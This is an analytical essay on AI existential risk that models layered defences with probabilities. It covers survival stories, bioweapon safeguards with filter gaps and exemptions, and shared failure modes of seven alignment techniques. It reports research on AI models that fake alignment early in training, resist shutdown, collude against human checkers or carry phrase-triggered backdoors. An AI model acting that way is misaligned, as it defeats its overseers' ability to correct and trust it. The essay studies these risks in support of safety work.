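If a hundred independent systems must be overseen at once, each has to be about a hundred times safer to keep the overall risk the same as for one system. Engineers sometimes describe reliability by counting nines, so 99.9% is three nines. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that systems that create existential risk need ever more nines, because humanity can't recover from even one failure.

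The total risk over time can stay limited if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. The yearly risk could fall like this if AI improves safety techniques faster than it creates new dangers.

Cappelen and colleagues expect progress to be uneven, with new abilities sometimes outpacing the techniques for controlling them. If one such period occurs each century and carries a 5% chance of disaster, with no risk at other times, humanity has a 60% chance of surviving a thousand years and a 21% chance of surviving three thousand. They also predict that developers who build safe systems will go on to build more powerful and less controllable ones.

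The calculation is too pessimistic if failures in different years have the same cause. Suppose there is a 95% chance that people find a method of oversight that never fails, and a 5% chance that their method has a 2% chance of failing each year. The overall risk in the first year is 0.1%, as in the middle row of the table, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is 95% instead of 36.8%. Much of the uncertainty is probably shared across years in this way, because nobody yet knows whether oversight of extremely powerful AI can work at all.

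Alignment and bans have to keep working too. If a powerful AI system had no interest in people and left Earth, companies would try again until they had one they could use. A ban has to hold in every country that could break it. Nobody has to maintain a technical plateau if it comes from a permanent limit of nature.

Survival also depends on whether people can repair a failed layer. Suppose two independent layers each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. If a failed layer stays broken, the chance that at least one still works after a century is 59.8%. If people always restore a failed layer before the next year, the chance of getting through the century without both failing at once is 99.0%. A ban on AI may be hard to restore once it has lapsed, because giving up AI will be hard for economies that have come to depend on it.

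### When preventing accidents makes a ban less likely

Strengthening one layer can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident is one of the more plausible ways to get a ban, because it could convince people that AI is dangerous and help governments agree on what to forbid. Preventing accidents could therefore make a ban less likely. In their example, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody restricts further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity.

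Whether prevention backfires depends on how much the technology helps later. Suppose the alignment fan thinks that the accident would raise the chance of a successful ban from 20% to 30%. If the other numbers stay the same, the results are:

| | Ban fails | Oversight fails | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accident happens | 70% | 60% | 18.9% |
| Technology prevents it but doesn't help later | 80% | 60% | 21.6% |
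| Technology prevents it and also helps later | 80% | 50% | 18.0% |

Prevention lowers the total risk if the technology brings oversight's chance of failure below 52.5%. Even when it doesn't, it saves the city.

The example also assumes that nobody learns from the narrow escape, although Cappelen and colleagues say elsewhere that a near accident might be enough to prompt a ban. Preventing the accident and publicising how close it came could protect the city while keeping most of the political effect.

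How often accidents lead to bans is uncertain. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made it harder to build nuclear reactors. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has responded by banning them. An accident would probably lead to a ban on AI only if it were large, clearly the fault of AI, and hard to prevent by adjusting the system. Few accidents will meet all three conditions, so an increase of ten percentage points may be too high.

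Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", or working to turn an accident or near accident into a ban. They add that supporters of this approach may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident to licensing models in advance, since licensing prevents more accidents. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects that a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope of an accident is using its victims as a mere means to help others. Cappelen and colleagues replied in December 2025 that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. That reply is a better defence of preparing for accidents than of choosing rules because they prevent fewer accidents.

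Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, worry that accidents might not come in time. They would rather rely on the unrest that follows when AI takes people's jobs to build support for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of such unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. They also note that a ban in Europe might have no effect on the United States or China.

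Critics disagree about how a ban would affect the other layers. Sterri and Skjelbred think it would help two of the other survival strategies, presumably by giving people more time. Grossi warns that a failed attempt at a ban could backfire, because research funding might disappear while AI continues to improve itself, leaving people with outdated methods of oversight. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that could have produced safer reactors. In the alignment fan's case, an attempt that raises the chance of a ban from 20% to 30% is still worthwhile unless it raises oversight's chance of failure from 60% to more than about 69%. Governments could reduce this danger by continuing to fund safety research during a ban.

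Oversight could weaken alignment as well. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI systems might resist human attempts to control them, even if they would otherwise have left people alone. They therefore favour treating such systems as partners and giving them rights. This might make alignment more likely to succeed, but could also make a system that turns out to be dangerous harder to shut down.

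### Catastrophes and survival stories the model may miss

Vredenburgh mainly objects that the model assumes a sudden, decisive catastrophe. She uses Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks to argue that a technical plateau might not make humanity safe. Even fairly weak AI systems could gradually make institutions fragile if governments, armies and businesses all came to depend on them. She compares this to banks that slowly reduce their cash reserves. They can cover small losses by borrowing from one another, so nothing alarming happens until the whole system is close to collapse. Accidents may therefore come too late to prompt a ban, and she recommends monitoring society's resilience, much as central banks run stress tests.

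Cappelen and colleagues answer that their model can include gradual catastrophes because it covers thousands of years. If relatively weak AI caused extinction over several centuries, they would say there was no technical plateau, because the AI was powerful enough after all. This keeps the model consistent but makes a technical plateau less likely. If the moderate optimist therefore lowers the chance of a plateau from 50% to 30%, the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 8.75%. Oversight may also be less useful in these cases, since it is meant to detect AI systems that intend to destroy humanity, and a gradual collapse might not involve any such system.

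Vredenburgh also doubts that caution alone will lead to a ban. Under the precautionary principle, governments should avoid choices with a serious enough chance of disaster, but each new AI system may add too little risk to meet that threshold. A thousand independent decisions that each carry a 0.01% risk add up to a 9.5% chance of disaster. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem. They think the principle would still, in theory, require a ban at some point, because the risk eventually becomes too high and each year of development makes it harder to stop later.

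*Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues are too pessimistic about alignment. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power without wiping one another out, so Svarc thinks these traits alone don't show that AI would destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because they are comparably strong, and that humans might have no way to deter a far more powerful AI. They also cite experiments in which AI models pretended to share their developers' values or tried to avoid being shut down. The disagreement greatly affects the total risk, since raising the alignment fan's confidence in alignment from 50% to 90% would lower the chance of destruction from 21.6% to 4.3%.

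The list of layers may also be incomplete. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity could then survive even if the systems were misaligned and nobody could oversee them. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth survival story. This layer may not be very reliable, since the systems might cooperate against humanity or destroy it while fighting each other.

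Dung concludes that the method gives an upper bound on the risk, because any survival story it leaves out would lower the total. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. Grossi shows that it is hard to correct for unknown stories because nobody knows how many to add. Adding one with a 50% chance of success halves the moderate optimist's 6.25% to about 3.1%, while adding four such stories lowers it to 0.39%. The upper bound also holds only if the other probabilities are right, and forgetting that these are conditional can make the estimate too low.

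Dung suggests comparing the result with estimates that start from particular ways AI could destroy humanity, which give a lower bound because they leave out other ways. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. For example, Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% by 2070 is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25% for the next few thousand years. Part of the gap could come from definitions, since Carlsmith counts some losses of power that Cappelen and colleagues don't. If both used the same definition, nobody could consistently accept both numbers.

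## Safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons

Probability estimates for the four survival stories are mostly guesswork, because each story has to cover every kind of AI for thousands of years. The risk that someone will use AI to help make a biological weapon is much narrower. Several layers of safeguards against it already exist, and researchers have tested some of them.

As of late 2026, someone who attempted this would face six main safeguards:

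- AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests.
- Filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous exchanges.
- Developers vet the people who want access without the full filters.
- Firms that make DNA to order screen their orders and customers.
- The laboratory work is hard, even for someone with good instructions.
- If an attacker releases a pathogen anyway, public-health authorities try to contain the outbreak.

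Vetted users skip some of the filters, so the filters protect against everyone only if the vetting also works. The filters and the vetting are therefore in series, and together they form a single layer alongside refusal training.

### What AI developers do

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on new models that year because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan relies on security, restricted access, monitoring and safety training to prevent misuse, much the same combination that Anthropic uses.

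Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds the company uses. A model at the first, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at the second, CB-2, could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, puts that model at CB-1 but not CB-2.

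These are the company's own judgements. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, points out that Anthropic let third parties examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for several other risks but has disclosed no independent assessment of this one.

The filters are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a filter flags a request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate doctors, students and scientists. In August 2026 it retrained the filter, which reduced diverted biology questions by about 85%. Most of the newly allowed questions concern health and education, and the filter still diverts virology and drug development. Anthropic checked that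 the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it misses.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations that need a less restricted version must apply for Mythos. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to monitor for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

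It is hard to say how often these safeguards fail. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. The company pays outside testers up to $45,000 for finding a general way around its filters, and more than 100 testers were active in an average month. It knew of no such method that had circulated publicly since May 2025. Testers found some privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix those than it had hoped.

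Anthropic had earlier predicted that an effective, publicly known way around the filters would be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. The length of each gap matters as much as the total, because Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need weeks or months of steady help. If the filters were down for 10% of a year, five weeks in a row would be far more useful to an attacker than 36 scattered days. Quick repairs can therefore protect people even if new gaps keep appearing.

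### An eleven-month gap

One of Anthropic's own gaps lasted much longer. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biological filters did not cover the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with models on those platforms, and the filters checked none of them.

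The filters worked normally for the public during this period. But a filter layer has to cover every access route to the model, so the routes are in series and one uncovered platform is enough to defeat the layer. Anthropic regularly ran the same test questions through its main service and two cloud platforms to check that all three blocked the same things, but this test could not find a fault on any other platform.

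The gap was also a common-cause failure, because a single software setting, intended only for internal use, turned off both the filters and the logging. Logs normally serve as a backup by letting staff find misuse that the filters missed. Vetting was also weak. Outside vendors hired the contractors, and Anthropic found that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled kind of attacker it worries about. The only remaining safeguard was presumably the models' training to refuse.

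Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. This is reassuring, but a single AI model did the search and could have missed something. In February 2026, while the filters were still off for contractors, Anthropic had judged that its models added very little to the risk of catastrophe from known biological and chemical weapons. A reliable estimate of a layer's strength depends on a complete list of the places where the layer has to work.

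Deliberate exemptions have the same series structure. By February, Anthropic had agreed to let up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company use its models without the filters, along with a few hundred others and an unlimited number of users with US security clearances. If each exempt user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing control of it, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 9.5% for 10,000 users and 39% for 50,000. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions to individual employees who need them rather than to whole organisations, which reduces the number of exempt users.

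### The novice trial

An attacker who gets help from an AI model still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much of an obstacle that is. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Each worked alone on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus, using harmless substitutes. They were trained in safety and in how to use AI, but not in biology.

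The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety filters, so the trial measured how often laboratory work stops a novice when the filters have already failed, which is the conditional probability needed in the formula for parallel layers.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce.

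The trial was too small to show that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

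An attacker needs every step to work, so small gains at each step can multiply into a large one. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make all three together almost 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimate a much smaller increase for the three central tasks, 1.32 times, but their estimate is very uncertain.

AI seems to have helped more with planning than with practical work. In a trial that Anthropic describes in its February report, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Every participant still made critical errors. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video teaches manual skills better than text does.

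These findings may not apply well to late 2026. The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Anthropic now says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. Nobody has published a trial of similar size with comparable models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the 2026 report also found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk, given the practical barriers.

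The experiment was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might take years.

A 6% success rate is also less reassuring if many people try. If twenty people each independently had a 6% chance, there would be a 71% chance that at least one would succeed. This is not an estimate of the danger, because completing the tasks in the trial is still a long way from making a weapon. But the difficulty of laboratory work has to stop every attacker, so the attempts are in series.

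Laboratory difficulty is a much weaker layer against trained scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Stopping such scientists depends more on the layers before and after the laboratory.

### Five developers in series

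An attacker turned away by one developer can try another. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each one's safeguards fail independently 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five fails is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Refusal training and filters are parallel layers within each company, but the five companies are in series, because the safeguards at all of them have to hold. Each company could truthfully report that its safeguards work 90% of the time, while an attacker who can try all five gets help 41% of the time.

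Improving one company's safeguards does little to change this:

| Change | At least one fails, if all five start at 10% | At least one fails, if one starts at 50% and four at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 67.2% |
| One of the 10% developers halves its failure probability | 37.7% | 65.4% |
| One of the 10% developers becomes perfect | 34.4% | 63.6% |
| All five halve their failure probabilities | 22.6% | 38.9% |

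When one developer's safeguards are much worse than the others', bringing them up to the same standard lowers the total risk from 67.2% to 41.0%. Perfecting the safeguards of one of the more careful developers instead lowers it by less than four percentage points.

Assuming that the filters fail independently is pessimistic here, as in other series systems. If all five companies used the same filter and it failed at all of them at once, the attacker would get help only 10% of the time. That may be a reason for developers to share their best filter, even though using the same filter twice within one company would add little protection.

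The calculation also assumes that the models are equally useful to an attacker. If one company is well ahead of the others, an attacker can't get the same help elsewhere, so that company's safeguards are not in series with anyone else's. Extra protection is then very valuable, but only until a competitor catches up.

Anthropic's practice of passing blocked questions to a weaker model depends on the same kind of lead. In August 2026, the company considered Opus 5 weak enough in biology to answer questions that Fable 5 should not answer. The next Opus model, released in September, differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's chemical and biological tests, and Anthropic gave it the same expanded safeguards as Fable.

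Records of real misuse are only weak evidence of how attackers choose between models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including biological ones. The cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos. Attackers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards, but those models were also available for longer and to more people, and a company can count only the misuse it notices.

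### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's filters, user checks and monitoring. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that misuse of these open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

Suppose a sixth developer joins the five in the example and publishes an equally capable model with no effective protection. The chance that at least one source of help is open rises from 41% to 100%. Safeguards at the other five companies then give no added protection against an attacker who knows about the sixth model and can run it. Nobody can recall that model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas a company can repair a faulty filter in days or weeks.

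Filtering a model's training data can provide some protection even after its weights are published. Anthropic left certain material out of the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 to make it less capable of dangerous work. Anthropic keeps that model's weights private, but a developer planning to publish a model could filter its data in the same way. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights might be able to undo the effect, so filtering may work better against novices than experts.

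Stolen weights would have similar effects, so developers' security belongs in the same series. Anthropic believes most attackers would find its weights hard to steal, but it excludes skilled insiders and government-backed groups from that claim.

Safeguards on other models still have some value after a capable open-weight model appears. Many would-be attackers are disorganised, and some would give up after a refusal or lack the equipment to run a large model. The series formula assumes an attacker who tries every option, so it gives an upper limit on the damage from one weak provider.

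### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening is a shared layer because it works regardless of which AI model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all.

Gene synthesis suppliers, like AI developers, are in series because an attacker needs to find only one with weak safeguards. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen both orders and customers, has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. An attacker who looks for a firm that doesn't screen faces a much weaker layer than that figure suggests, since 80% of orders would go to members only if attackers chose suppliers at random.

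Suppose there are five DNA firms as well as five AI developers, and each has safeguards that fail independently 10% of the time. The safeguards at a single developer and a single DNA firm would both fail only 1% of the time. An attacker who can try all ten companies has a 41% chance of finding a gap in each layer, and so a 16.8% chance (0.41 × 0.41) of finding a gap in both. If one DNA firm doesn't screen at all, the chance of finding a gap in both rises to 41%, and screening at the other four no longer stops that attacker.

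A law that covers every DNA supplier would help more than better screening at firms that already screen well. It would have to apply in every country that exports DNA, or importing countries would have to check what arrives. Screening has an advantage over AI safeguards because a supplier has to make and ship each order. A firm that starts screening can cover all its future customers, whereas a developer that has already published a model can't do the same for its future users.

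### Responding to an outbreak

The parts of a public-health response are largely in series, since a vaccine helps only if people detect the disease, develop the vaccine in time and distribute it.

Covid-19 showed how unreliable this layer can be. In its February report, Anthropic cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths and concludes that robust defences against biological weapons are hard to build. It adds that an attack might come with little warning. The pandemic came nowhere near ending civilisation, but a deliberately designed disease could be worse.

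A country's response depends partly on its neighbours, because an outbreak that one government misses can spread to other countries. But the layer can be useful without every country taking part, because a country with good protective equipment and fast vaccine production can save many of its own people even if others are unprepared. IISD's summary notes that the 2026 report gives this kind of resilience a critical role in managing harm from AI, and calls for institutions that can respond to new threats.

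### Where another safeguard helps

The safeguards differ in who can undermine them:

| Safeguard | Who has to take part | Protection if a capable model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, filters and vetting | Every developer with a capable enough model | Little |
| DNA screening | Every firm that sells custom DNA | Unchanged |
| Difficulty of laboratory work | Nobody | Weaker, if the model gives good practical help |
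| Public-health response | Each country for its own protection, and all of them for early detection | Mostly unchanged |

Funding for parallel safety layers should depend on how much it reduces each layer's failure probability in relative terms, and each company's effort should be judged by the relative reduction it achieves for the whole layer. When one of five equal developers halves its own failure probability, the chance that an attacker gets help from any of them falls from 41.0% to 37.7%, a relative reduction of only 8%. The reduction is less than 3% if one of the other four developers fails half the time, and zero if an equally capable open-weight model has no effective protection.

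Making the public-health response 8% less likely to fail would therefore lower the risk of a global catastrophe as much as halving the failures at one careful company. A better response would also help against natural pandemics and attackers who don't use AI.

A careful developer still has good reasons to maintain its safeguards. In the example with five equal developers, if one dropped its safeguards, the attacker's chance of getting help would rise from 41% to 100%. A careful developer also has to safeguard any ability that no other model offers. After that, it can probably reduce the risk more by helping other developers adopt its filters than by adding another one of its own. In the same example, a filter that halves the failures at all five developers lowers the attacker's chance of getting help to 22.6%, a larger reduction than perfect safeguards at any one of them would achieve.

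## Seven alignment techniques and the failure modes they share

The safeguards against an engineered pathogen include software filters, DNA screening and the difficulty of laboratory work. These have little in common, so they are unlikely to all fail for the same reason. AI alignment techniques are much more alike, since most train similar models in similar ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares seven of these techniques to see how often the same condition could defeat several of them. All seven belong to the alignment layer, one of four that Cappelen and colleagues describe.

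Many AI safety researchers once hoped for a single solution to alignment. More now favour "defence in depth", which means using several safeguards so that people stay safe even if some fail. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. Dung and Mai also prefer it, because they doubt that any one technique can be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe. Dung said in an interview that AI companies and regulators had done little systematic thinking about what defence in depth requires, and that he was surprised this work had been left to two academics.

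The benefit of combining techniques depends on how correlated their failures are. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so the other nine add nothing to the first. A single technique that fails 1% of the time would then be ten times as safe as all ten combined.

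Even a small overlap in failure modes removes most of the benefit of combining techniques, as it did for the three components in the first section. If one percentage point of each technique's 10% failure rate comes from a condition that makes all ten fail, they fail together about 1% of the time, which is a hundred million times the rate for independent techniques.

A blog post, *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), had already argued for combining techniques and warned that a powerful misaligned AI might break them all at once. It gives the chance of doom as (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that each of N techniques fails. But this is the series formula, which gives the chance that all N techniques work. For ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, that chance is 35%. The chance that all of them fail is p^N.

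### The techniques

Dung and Mai chose techniques that represent the main kinds of alignment research:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): an AI model does the rating, guided by a written set of principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up doing better than its supervisor.
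- AI debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weak AI systems, developers train a stronger system to do the whole task, and the process repeats.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
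- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own.

Developers routinely use RLHF, partly because it also makes models more helpful. Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained with debate or iterated amplification, and Scientist AI is still mostly a proposal.

### The failure modes

A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to keep people safe. Some failure modes are specific to one technique. Debate, for example, may fail if it is easier to persuade people of falsehoods than of truths. Dung and Mai concentrate on seven general ones, because these could defeat several techniques at once:

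- Safety tax: the technique costs money or makes the AI less capable, and developers are unwilling or unable to accept that. A rule to build only AI as weak as that of 2010 would be safe, but hardly anyone would follow it.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes too capable for the technique, or improves too suddenly.
- Early deception: AI systems learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
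- Collusion: AI systems that should be checking one another cooperate against people instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas. In one experiment, models that learned to write insecure computer code began to behave badly on other subjects too.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it, so raters can't give reliable feedback.
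- Bad generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in unfamiliar situations.

In the table below, "yes" means Dung and Mai consider the technique prone to the failure mode, and a question mark means they found the answer unclear.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
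| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Bad generalisation affects six of the seven techniques, more than any other failure mode. Großmann (2026) explains in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that it is hard to avoid because developers can give a model only a limited number of ratings, examples or principles, and the model has to extend them to situations that nobody tested.

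Scientist AI is the only exception in the table, because it avoids giving the system goals rather than training it to have good ones, but this exception is doubtful. Dung and Mai say that iterated amplification might generalise badly because it still relies on neural networks. Scientist AI relies on them too, so if the same reasoning applies to it, all seven techniques share a failure mode.

Early deception threatens every technique that developers can easily use today. A deceptive model could give the answers that raters want until developers release it, then pursue its real goals. Debate does better because an opposing AI has a reason to expose the deception, and honest debaters can provably win under idealised conditions. But this protection disappears if the debaters collude, so debate's "no" for deception depends partly on avoiding that separate failure mode.

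Debate also depends on the human judge. If an AI system becomes far more capable than people, the judge may be unable to follow the argument even when a rival AI points out mistakes. Dung and Mai compare this to asking gorillas to judge a debate between humans.

### Which techniques overlap

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes, and RLHF has five of them. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the standard way of building models, which all three techniques use. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and then adjust its behaviour with examples and feedback.

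In an experiment they cite, Hubinger and colleagues found a shared weakness of this kind. The researchers gave models a hidden "backdoor", so that a particular phrase in a prompt would trigger bad behaviour. Training on examples of good behaviour, RLHF, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could all fail to remove it, even when combined.

Combining techniques helps only if at least one of them resists each failure mode. The table implies the following results for some possible combinations:

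| Combination | Failure modes that affect every technique in it |
|---|---|
| RLHF alone | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong | The same five |
| Those three and representation engineering | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Debate and representation engineering | Bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI and representation engineering | None |

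Adding RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation to RLHF covers none of its failure modes, while adding representation engineering covers three of the five. Dung and Mai consider these four techniques the easiest to combine. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its values together, so they fit less easily into the standard process. Scientist AI might need a different kind of model, and nobody yet knows whether it works alongside the other techniques.

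### When a less reliable technique is the better addition

Suppose a developer already uses technique A, which fails 10% of the time, and can add either B or C, but not both. B fails 5% of the time, but only when A also fails. C fails 30% of the time, independently of A.

| | Fails overall | Fails when A has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add B to A | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Add C to A | 30% | 30% | 3% |

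C is a better addition to A than B is, even though C fails six times as often as B. The second technique matters only when A has failed, and in those cases B works only half the time. C would still be the better addition if it failed 49% of the time. A developer who could use only one technique should choose B over A or C.

This is the same conditional probability that matters for prevention, response and resilience. Testing each technique separately would rank B above C. It would be more useful to collect cases in which a model misbehaves despite its existing training and count how many each new technique catches.

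### Research priorities

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual failure modes over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as existing techniques. They see particular promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each resists failure modes that affect the other. AI companies already have the equipment to study this combination. It is unclear whether debate works in practice, and whether a small amount of debate training would prevent early deception.

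They also recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which avoid most of the failure modes but have a high safety tax. A company that adopted either might fall behind its competitors, so they suggest governments fund the research. They think Scientist AI is the more practical of the two because it doesn't need people to break down every task.

Adoption and effectiveness are in series, since a technique protects people only if developers use it and it works. If Scientist AI had a 95% chance of working but only a 20% chance of being adopted, it would have a 19% chance of protecting people. A cheap technique with a 40% chance of working would do better if every developer used it. Political measures that make developers more willing to pay for safety could therefore be as valuable as better techniques. Scientist AI could also be used to check ordinary AI systems instead of replacing them,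 which might cost less.

Research on generalisation is another priority, because progress on a shared failure mode could improve several techniques at once. In the earlier example, ten techniques have a 1% chance of failing together, and almost all of that risk comes from one shared condition. Halving the chance of that condition roughly halves the total risk, while halving all the failures that the techniques don't share would barely change it.

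Dung and Mai suggest that some techniques may be worth developing and keeping in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being switched off, for example, developers could change to a training method designed to prevent that. A reserve is itself a series system, because it works only if developers notice the problem in time, can still replace the dangerous systems, and have a substitute that works.

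### Problems with the table

The table's entries are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. Their text sometimes contradicts the table. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The text also lists capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table has a question mark there. These contradictions appear in both the October 2025 preprint and the version published in July 2026.

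The discrepancies between the text and the table matter most for iterated amplification, which has four failure modes according to the text but two according to the table. Four would weaken the case for funding it. Even with two, it has as many as representation engineering, which is much cheaper. The overlap between RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation is a more reliable finding, because the three train models in such similar ways.

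Counting failure modes can also mislead, because the table doesn't estimate how likely each one is. A technique works only if none of its failure modes defeats it, so the failure modes act like components in series. Suppose one technique has six independent failure modes that each defeat it 5% of the time, and another has two that each defeat it 40% of the time. The first technique fails 26% of the time and the second 64%.

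Engineers have a standard way to include this information. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes "failure mode and effects analysis", which lists how each component might fail, what could cause the failure and what would follow. A more detailed version also ranks the failures, usually by severity and probability. The paper applies this version to deceptive alignment in a model trained with RLHF, and rates the severity "catastrophic" and the probability low but above zero. Dung and Mai's table is closer to the simpler version.

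Techniques that share a failure mode don't necessarily fail together, and the table doesn't show how likely they are to do so. Suppose early deception has a 20% chance of occurring, and three techniques are all prone to it. If deception always defeats all three, they fail together 20% of the time. If each still has an independent 50% chance of working against a deceptive model, they all fail only 2.5% of the time.

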